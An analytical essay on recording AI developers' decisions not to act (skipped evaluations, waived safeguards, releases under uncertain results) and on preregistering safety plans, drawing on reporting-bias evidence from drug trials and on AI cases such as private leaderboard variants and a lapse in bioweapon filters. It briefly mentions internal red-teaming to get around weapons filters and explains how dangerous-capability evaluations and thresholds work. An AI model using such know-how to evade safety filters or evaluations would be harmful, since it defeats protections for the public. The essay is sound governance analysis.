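# Recording decisions not to act in AI safety documentation

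## What counts as a decision not to act

Companies that build advanced AI publish safety reports on their models, describing the dangerous abilities they tested for, the results, and the safeguards they added. Recording decisions not to act means also listing each safety step the company chose to leave out, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever decided. This follows the example of medicine, where researchers enter clinical trials in a public registry, ideally before the first patient enrols, so that anyone can later compare what they planned with what they published. Whether AI developers should keep similar records, and whether outsiders could use them to hold developers to account, depends first on what the records should contain.

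### From testing to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, its developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do, to help judge its safety. The methods vary widely. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that the biological evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. A low score is hard to interpret on its own, because the model may have failed only because it lacked good prompts or the right tools. Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's best performance.

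The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy calls for stronger protection. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. No test measures that directly. Staff have to infer what a stranger with bad intentions could achieve from quiz scores, laboratory exercises and expert opinion, and careful people can disagree about what the same scores show.

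If the model has crossed a threshold, the next step is mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk from the model. Examples include blocking requests for help with weapons, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). Under OpenAI's policy, the company may not release a model at the High threshold until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk.

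Someone then decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make this decision together. They can decide to wait. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. If the release is approved, the developer publishes a system card with the model, which some developers call a model card. This public report describes the model's tests and safeguards. In practice, developers also test during training and after release, and a model that has received new mitigations may go through the assessment again from the start.

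### The rules developers work under

Most decisions not to act are made under a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results call for mitigations, and who decides. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. All twelve policies cover mitigations for released models, but only nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and seven cover elicitation. The same omission can therefore violate one company's commitments but not another's.

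Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original version paired levels of capability with required mitigations, and the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put those mitigations in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July 8, and the company describes it as a "voluntary framework". Besides a system card for each new model, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its models together and explains whether, in the company's view, their benefits justify their risks. A changelog at the back of the policy lists the amendments since 2023.

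The European counterpart is the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. It also sends a Model Report, a safety report on the model, to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest articulation to date of what the EU expects of frontier developers.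 Signing is voluntary, and a developer may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, but the Act itself is binding. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Three kinds of omission

A decision not to act is a choice to leave out a safety step that was planned, required or expected. The definition is limited to these steps because every developer skips countless conceivable tests, and a list of them all would not be useful. A step is planned if it is in the developer's own plan, required if it falls under a rule the developer has accepted, and expected if the developer has done it so regularly that readers assume it. "Expected" is the least precise of these terms and the most likely to cause disputes.

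The simplest case is a skipped evaluation, where the developer does not run a test that the baseline includes. A cut-down version of the test, with fewer attempts or weaker elicitation, raises the same issue if the developer had planned to run the full one.

Waiving a mitigation means deciding not to apply a required safeguard in a particular case, while the requirement remains in force. A delay is a temporary waiver, so "we will add the filter in September" counts as a waiver until September.

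The remaining kind of decision not to act is releasing a model when test results neither show that it has crossed a threshold nor rule it out. The developer has not done the further work that would have settled the question, such as a larger trial. It has also declined to take the precaution of treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

An invented example contains all three. A developer plans to release a model on June 1. Its public framework lists evaluations for biology, hacking and autonomous research, and requires a misuse filter on all customer access to the model. In April the head of testing drops the hacking evaluation, which takes three weeks and went badly for the previous model. In May a large customer complains that the filter slows its service, and the safety lead exempts that customer until September. The biology trial then finishes. The framework sets the threshold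 at novices getting twice as far with the model as without it. The trial's estimate is 1.6 times, with an uncertainty range from 0.9 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well over the threshold, or the model could be no help at all. A bigger trial would take until August, but the chief executive releases the model on June 1 as planned.

Each of these choices might be reasonable. The previous model's score is some evidence, exempting one customer creates limited exposure, and 1.6 is less than 2. But the system card could give the autonomy results, describe the filter, and report that the biology trial did not show the model to be over the threshold, without including any false statements. A careful reader who checked the card against the framework would notice that the hacking results were missing, but wouldn't know why. That reader would have no way to learn about the customer's exemption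 or how wide the uncertainty range was.

### Oversights and changes of rule

A safeguard can be missing without anyone having decided to leave it out. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic had disclosed in a Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from the company's own teams.

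Nothing in that account suggests that anyone weighed the filters against another goal and chose to do without them. Their absence looks like an oversight, and a decision log would have had no entry for it during those eleven months, because people can only log what they know they are doing. Finding such gaps takes audits and technical monitoring. Once somebody notices an oversight and leaves it in place, it becomes a decision and should be logged.

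It is often hard to tell afterwards whether a lapse was a decision or an oversight. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) reports an October 2024 review of the company's first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and explained that the extra time had allowed better elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking its own compliance. The late finish sounds like a choice and the missing techniques sound like an oversight, but the public account is too short to confirm either. An entry written at the time would have shown whether each was a choice or an oversight.

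The same episode shows how a waiver differs from a rule change. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. If it had kept the three-month rule and excused that one round, that would have been a waiver. Under the six-month rule, a five-month gap complies and needs no waiver.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections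 would determine how fast the field moves. Anthropic openly replaced the rule on a stated date rather than exempting a particular model from it. A step whose absence needed explaining in 2025 may therefore need no explanation a year later, so readers need the history of the rules to understand a log.

### Plan, log and disclosure

People who call for more transparency about such choices may mean any of three records, and a developer can have one without the others.

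Preregistration means recording a dated plan of tests, measures and decision rules before anyone knows the results. For the invented release, that would be a document from March naming the three evaluations, setting the biology threshold at 2, and stating what the company would do if the uncertainty range extended to both sides of it. Anthropic does something close to this for its research goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal, dated February 19, 2026, to find ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for discovering such weaknesses. The goal had a target date of January 1, 2027 and named the comparison that would decide whether it had been met. Anthropic recorded it as completed on October 6, and anyone can now check that claim against the February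 wording. That wording left room for judgement because it gave no figure for how much better the internal findings had to be.

A decision log is a dated record of decisions not to act, with the reason, the evidence and the person responsible for each. Staff write each entry when they make the decision. In the invented developer's log, the April entry would record that the head of testing had dropped the hacking evaluation because the previous model had scored poorly. A plan written in March could not have included this decision, because nobody had yet thought of dropping the test. Recording it in April matters because, if the model later turns out to be a capable hacker, the entry will still show what the head of testing knew and believed before there was any need for an excuse.

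Disclosure means giving information to outsiders, whether the public, a regulator or an auditor. A company might keep a thorough log and show it to no one, or it might disclose an omission it never logged, using memory and old messages to reconstruct it months later. The audience also varies. A Model Report under the EU Code goes to the AI Office, while Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed and gives the full text to at least 200 employees.

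### The argument in six premises

The case for recording is that developers should commit to their safety plans in advance and log each decision not to act, because outsiders could then hold them to account. Accountability here means that a decision-maker must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Records lead to this accountability only if six things are true.

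1. Omissions change what a report shows. If developers tend to leave out the tests and results that would look bad, someone who reads only the published ones will think a model safer than it is.
2. Fixing a plan in advance reduces that distortion. People who have committed themselves to a test and a way of scoring it have less freedom to pick whichever result suits them.
3. A fixed plan exposes later changes. Anyone with the dated plan can lay it beside the final report and see where the two differ.
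4. AI safety decisions can be recorded in this way. The tests must be stable enough to plan and the decisions distinct enough to write down, which is not obvious in a field where Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024 partly because its best tests changed so often.
5. The cost is bearable. That includes staff time and delay, the exposure of secrets, and the risk that people write less candidly once they expect a regulator or a court to read them.
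6. Somebody reads the record and can act on it.

Any one of the premises could be false while the others are true. For example, omissions might badly distort the picture while advance plans do little to correct it, or the records might be accurate and easy to keep, but nobody might read them. Each premise is therefore tested separately below, in this order, starting with the effect of missing results, where medicine has the longest experience.

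## How unreported results distort the evidence

Reporting distorts the evidence when a result affects whether or how the developer reports it. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, call this reporting bias. If a developer instead tossed a coin to decide which test results to publish, readers would have less information but still a fair sample. Reporting bias can hide whole studies, or particular results from studies that do appear. Similarly, a system card could omit an evaluation entirely, or include it but give only the best of several scores.

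### Picking the best of ten tests

Suppose a model really is dangerous, but the tests for the danger are noisy, so that each has a 20% chance of giving a reassuring result anyway. A developer that runs one test and publishes the result will wrongly reassure its readers one time in five. A developer that runs several and publishes only the most reassuring will do so much more often. If p is the chance that one test reassures, and the tests err independently, the chance that none of n tests reassures is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one reassuring result is therefore

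1 − (1 − p)^n

If each test independently has a 20% chance of giving a falsely reassuring result, the chance of getting at least one such result is 49% with three tests, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Even if the chance per test were only 5%, ten tests would produce at least one falsely reassuring result 40% of the time.

Selection also changes how much a reader should learn from the result. Suppose a safe model passes each test 80% of the time, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time, and the reader starts out undecided, at 50%. If the developer planned and ran a single test, a pass should raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe to 80%. If the developer ran ten tests and reported only the best result, a safe model was almost certain to produce a pass, but a dangerous model had an 89% chance of producing one too. The reader's confidence should then rise only to 53%.

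All ten results together would have settled whether the model was dangerous. A dangerous model passes two of the ten tests on average, and is about 4,000 times as likely as a safe one to pass exactly two. The developer discarded nearly all of this information by choosing which results to report.

Real tests are rarely independent. If all ten used the same weak prompts, they would tend to give the same reassuring result, and running more of them would raise the chance of a false pass by less than the formula implies. But a single experiment can give a developer ten results to choose from. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 reanalysis of one clinical trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% or by 6%. The reanalysis showed how much freedom the original researchers had, not that they had picked a convenient definition.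 Evaluation teams have similar freedom when they decide how many attempts to allow a model and what counts as a success.

### What to infer from silence

A reader who notices that a test is missing can still learn something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Imagine that a reader knows a developer ran a hacking evaluation and thinks there was a 30% chance of a bad result. The reader also believes that developers publish 90% of good results but only 40% of bad ones. Then

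P(bad | silence) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.72

In 100 such cases there would be 30 bad results, 18 of them unpublished, and 70 good results, seven of them unpublished. Since 18 of the 25 unpublished results would be bad, a reader who finds no published result should raise the probability of a bad one from 30% to 72%. If developers published good and bad results at the same rate, the probability would stay at 30%. If readers reason this way, developers with good results have a strong reason to publish them, which makes any result that remains unpublished even more likely to be bad.

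The calculation changes a lot if the reader doesn't know whether the test took place. Suppose only half of developers run it, and those who skip it do so for reasons unrelated to the likely result. For every 25 developers who ran the test and kept quiet, there are 100 who never ran it. Only 14% of the silent developers are hiding a bad result. If we also count the untested models that would have had a bad result, the chance that a silent developer's model is a capable hacker is 38%, barely above the reader's initial estimate.

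A developer hiding a bad result can therefore look like one that skipped the test. A trustworthy note that the test took place, even without the score, would raise the reader's estimate from 38% to 72%, and a trustworthy note that it didn't would lower the estimate back to 30%. The numbers are invented, but the estimate would move in the same directions whenever developers publish bad results less often than good ones.

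### The size of the effect in medicine

Researchers can measure unusually cleanly how unreported results distort the evidence on antidepressants, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received results that journals never printed. A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in support, state beforehand how it will analyse the data, and then submit the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they found none. They then compared each article's most prominent result with the FDA's verdict on the trial's primary outcome, the measurement the researchers had chosen in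 advance to decide whether the drug worked.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with FDA | Article presents trial as positive, against FDA | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. The table also shows that the lack of an article was evidence of a negative or questionable result. Of all the trials, 49% had such a result, compared with 22 of the 23 trials without an article, or 96%. A reader would have needed the FDA's list of trials to draw that inference.

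The missing results also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's full data, so the articles inflated it by about a third. The FDA's figures for only the published trials give 0.37, which suggests that missing trials caused somewhat more than half of the gap and favourable write-ups caused the rest. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so the distortion was in the size of the benefit. The study could not determine whether companies had withheld the missing results or journals had rejected them. A developer publishes its own system card, so any result missing from the card was left out by the developer.

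*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, and found a smaller problem. All 15 positive trials had an article that agreed with the FDA, as did seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). The follow-up, which counted slightly differently, put the share of negative trials with such an article at 11% for the older drugs. Six negative trials had no article, and five of those were trials of vilazodone. The effect size was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap fell to about zero.

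The improvement came after journals and US law began to require trial registration, although lawsuits and bad publicity may have contributed. The follow-up covered four drugs and 30 trials, which is too few to separate these causes. It does show that the amount of reporting bias can change, so the 2008 figures are a poor guide to how much to expect in another field.

Reporting bias also affects systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the trials on a question and often pool them into one estimate. Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials*, examined 283 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for careful reviews. In 34% of them, at least one trial's report had probably omitted the review's main outcome, or covered it only in part, because the result was not statistically significant. The researchers checked these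 judgements by asking the people who had run the trials. Among the trials for which they received answers, they had correctly identified seven of the eight with biased reporting and 43 of the 54 without it.

Kirkham and colleagues then estimated how much the unreported results could have changed the reviews' conclusions. Of 42 statistically significant pooled results, eight lost their significance after adjustment for the missing data, and 11 had overstated the effect by at least 20%. The adjustment assumed the largest bias that the suspect trials could have caused, so both counts are upper limits for those trials. Only 7% of the reviews had mentioned this kind of bias, so readers had little warning about which conclusions were fragile.

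### Private variants on a public leaderboard

One of the best-documented cases of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity rather than safety. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could privately enter several unreleased variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they preferred. The researchers counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta on the site between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

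Every score contains some luck, so the best score among several variants of a model will on average be too high, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten.

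LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said the scores of the two identical copies did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena's own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that if a company tries 20 variants and releases the one that is truly best, the leaderboard has worked as intended, and only the part of the winning score that comes from luck is bias.

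That distinction is sound, and it implies less score inflation than the simulated 50 points. The identical copies had margins of error of about ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. The excess would shrink as more people voted. If the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

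But the defence works only if the company releases the variant that earned the score, and Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard did not guarantee this. New votes also can't correct a set of scores that no single model achieved. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

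### Results with or without safeguards

Developers can test a model before or after adding mitigations, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Tests without mitigations estimate what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting round its safeguards. Tests with mitigations estimate what an ordinary customer could get from it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what companies had published and found that few reported both kinds of result.

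For Gemini 1.5, Google reported dangerous-capability tests only on the version with mitigations. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for weapons risks and did not report how well the safeguards worked. Meta summed up its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear which version it had tested. OpenAI gave detailed results for o1 both with and without mitigations. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no dangerous-capability tests.

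Bowen and colleagues ran two tests on four models. The first had about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were related to weapons but harmless enough that the models rarely refused, so its score serves as a proxy for underlying ability. The second measured how often each model complied with 39 openly dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
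|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o complied with several times as many dangerous requests as o1, but a reader who saw only the first column would think the two equally risky. The second column alone would group o1 with Claude and Gemini, without showing that o1 knew more and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues present these figures as an illustration rather than a safety assessment, and 39 requests is a small sample.

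One could object that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model lacks a dangerous ability, its refusals hardly matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal results still show whether the safeguards would hold up for the next, more capable model. The objection is still reasonable as a defence of a particular release, provided the tests ruled the ability out. It is weaker when a developer relies on good refusal results instead, because they reveal little about what happens once somebody defeats the safeguards.

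None of this demonstrates reporting bias in the strict sense. Anthropic tested successive models without safeguards, which looks more like a habit than a reaction to a bad score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does not demonstrate it either. It compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard, and found that all three gave few examples of test questions and little detail about elicitation. Without this information, readers cannot judge a result, favorable or not.

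### Where the comparison with drug trials is weak

A drug trial estimates an average effect, and a missing trial shifts the average a little. Even for the older antidepressants, missing trials and favourable write-ups raised the estimate by only about a third. Researchers often run a safety test to find out whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. One clear success shows that it can, however many other attempts failed. Leaving out a single result could therefore reverse the conclusion, which makes selective reporting potentially more harmful in AI safety than in medicine.

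Side effects are a closer parallel to AI safety than benefits are, since a few serious cases can matter more than the average patient. *Selective reporting bias of harm outcomes within studies* (2014) found that 705 of 931 studies in a set of Cochrane reviews, or 76%, reported the review's main harm inadequately. The researchers suspected reporting bias in 63% of a sample of 393 studies that did not report the main harm. They judged this from the publications, without a regulator's files to check against.

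Trying many analyses in a drug trial and keeping only the best makes the drug look better than it is, but in a safety test, trying many times to make the model fail is good practice, and the developer should report the worst result. The EU Code of Practice requires methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes the use of "pass@5", which counts a success if any of five attempts works. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, five independent attempts will reveal the ability 23% of the time, and 100 will reveal it 99% of the time. A developer that truthfully reports no success in five attempts has hidden nothing, but the result is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Readers therefore need the number of attempts and the effort behind them as well as a full set of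 results.

The largest difference is that medical researchers could measure the distortion. Researchers have nothing comparable to the FDA's files for the tests that AI developers ran, so they can't work out what share of bad results goes unreported. For now, the case that system cards suffer from reporting bias rests on developers' incentives and on related examples such as the private leaderboard variants.

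## What registering a plan in advance achieves

In the earlier example of ten noisy tests, publishing only the best result made a dangerous model look safe 89% of the time. If the developer instead names beforehand the one test that will count, the figure falls to 20%, even if it still runs the other nine, because it can no longer choose among the results. For this to work, the developer has to name the test before seeing any scores, describe it precisely enough that no other test fits the description, and publish the result whatever it is. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have registered plans for years but have often broken at least one of these conditions, which helps explain why the evidence on preregistration is mixed.

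### How a trial registry works

The US government runs the largest trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which was created by a 1997 law and opened to the public in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what each trial's entry must contain: its purpose and design, who may take part, where it takes place, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The outcomes matter most for reporting bias, because a specific one such as "death from any cause within five years" commits researchers to a particular measurement, while "heart health" would let them pick from dozens later.

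The sponsor or lead researcher writes the entry and can edit it at any time, even after the trial has ended. Registry staff check entries for gaps and obvious errors but don't judge whether the trial is good. The registry keeps every earlier version with its date, so anyone who looks up the history can see changes to the plan. It also distinguishes "original" from "current" primary outcomes. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022) used this distinction in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* to check published trials against their first plans.

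Researchers began registering clinical trials routinely once they had something to lose by not doing so. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, ruled that from July 2005 its members would consider a new trial for publication only if it had been registered before the first patient enrolled. In 2007 Congress required most US drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage of testing to be registered within 21 days of the first patient enrolling, and required many trials to post their results. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no journal editor can reject one for lack of a registered plan.

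### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin produced the most striking figures in favour of registration. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Each cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so unpublished trials could not have distorted the comparison much.

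Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials had a registry entry before publication, and all of the later ones did.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Registration may have prevented researchers from presenting that measure as the primary outcome. If they had been free to do so, about half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000. This shows how much researchers could have raised the earlier success rate by picking outcomes after the fact, though it doesn't prove that they did.

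Several other things could have caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had compared drugs with alternatives that were harder to beat, but the share using a placebo had changed little, from 60% to 64%. Industry money was an unlikely cause, since it would tend to make results look better. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

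The choice of primary outcome doesn't explain why a smaller share of the later trials showed a benefit. By a rough count from the paper's lists, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used markers such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Markers are often easier to improve than survival. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

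All of the later trials in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot call the relationship causal. They also counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which is a weak test. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so their researchers probably registered them partway through. Registering then could still have limited the researchers' choices if they had not yet seen the results.

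### Detailed plans and vague ones

Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

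The gap is huge, but besides fixing a plan, a registered report removes the journal's chance to reject a dull result and the researchers' reason to bury one. The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. *Registered Reports*, an article promoting the format, recommends it partly as a way to encourage replications, and researchers who repeat a doubtful finding will get more negative results under any publishing rule. Studies of ordinary preregistration in psychology, where journals still decide after seeing the results, have found less consistent effects. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of a registered report would be a promise, made before testing, to publish the results of named evaluations however they turn out.

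Economics offers a better test of the plan itself, because the main registry for economists' experiments requires only an outline, and a detailed analysis plan is optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, and 44 of those registrations included a detailed plan.

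Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. By convention, an estimate is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Without p-hacking or selective publication, ratios close to 1.96 should fall above and below it about equally often. An excess just above 1.96 suggests that researchers p-hacked their results or that journals rejected those that fell short.

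Registration alone made almost no difference. The share of borderline results that fell on the significant side was two percentage points lower in registered trials, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But among registered trials, the share was about ten points lower where the researchers had filed a detailed plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that a significant result was 1.4 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when the trial had a detailed plan, and 2.1 times as likely when it had only a bare registration.

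The entries suggest why registration alone does so little. Many were vague, listing something like "health outcomes" when "incidence of cardiac arrest" would have committed the researchers to a specific measure. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned.

The ten-point difference calls for some caution because it comes from an analysis that Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered and call exploratory. The difference appeared at the usual 5% threshold for significance but not at the looser 10% one. Trials with detailed plans also did no better than unregistered trials, so part of the gap may reflect something unusual about the people who register without a plan. Evidence from medicine is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Fang and Humphreys that found no change in borderline results after medical journals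 began to require registration, and one by Oostrom that found registration requirements had reduced the bias of drug trials towards their sponsors.

These studies compare groups formed by researchers' own choices or by date, rather than randomly assigning some researchers to file a detailed plan. Careful researchers may both write detailed plans and avoid p-hacking, in which case requiring careless researchers to write plans would achieve less than the figures suggest. Brodeur and colleagues make the same point about compulsory plans. The evidence is therefore too weak to estimate how much distortion a registered plan would remove from AI safety reports. It more strongly supports the conclusion that a vague plan would remove very little, since a developer that registers "we will evaluate biological risk" has ruled nothing out.

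### Plans registered late

A detailed plan still fails if the researchers write it after seeing the data. Pellat and colleagues examined 101 randomised colorectal cancer trials published between March 2018 and March 2021, more than a decade after the journals' rule took effect. They found that 49 had been registered after the trial started. Some teams may have registered a week late, and others after studying early results. The registry shows when each trial was registered and when it began, so readers can at least discount a late plan.

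Readers would find it much harder to confirm that an AI developer registered its plan before testing than to confirm the same for a clinical trial. A trial takes months or years and leaves records in every hospital that takes part. A developer can run many evaluations in an afternoon, on its own computers, without anyone outside knowing. It could look at the score first and then register a plan with a pass mark that the model has already met. A date stamp, even a cryptographic one, would prove that the plan existed by a certain day, but the developer could still have run the test before then.

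Researchers who use language models as a tool can try many models and settings, then report whichever combination gives the desired answer. One way to avoid this is to register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) took this approach. The researchers had already tried their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for reading and excluding outputs, and which future models would qualify, namely mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released after the registration. Six qualifying models later appeared. The researchers treated the first as the real test of their hypotheses and labelled the analyses of the later ones exploratory.

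A safety team could register its tests before a model finishes training, when nobody can have seen the finished model's results. But the earlier the team writes the plan, the more likely the tests are to be too easy, or aimed at the wrong danger, by the time the model is ready.

### Whether AI evaluations can be fixed in advance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological evaluations, contains the most specific proposal for preregistering tests of dangerous capabilities. Under one of its 28 criteria, the developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer had preregistered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. This is meant to stop developers from changing their criteria when a model scores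 higher than they had hoped.

In the standard's invented example of a good answer, the developer tells the British and American government AI institutes before testing that it will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Sharing the plan privately keeps hazardous details out of public view while giving someone outside the company a dated copy. As worded, though, the criterion requires only disclosure, so a developer could satisfy it by admitting that it had preregistered nothing. McCaslin and colleagues also cite Paskov and colleagues' checklist for rigorous evaluations, which recommends preregistering the analysis.

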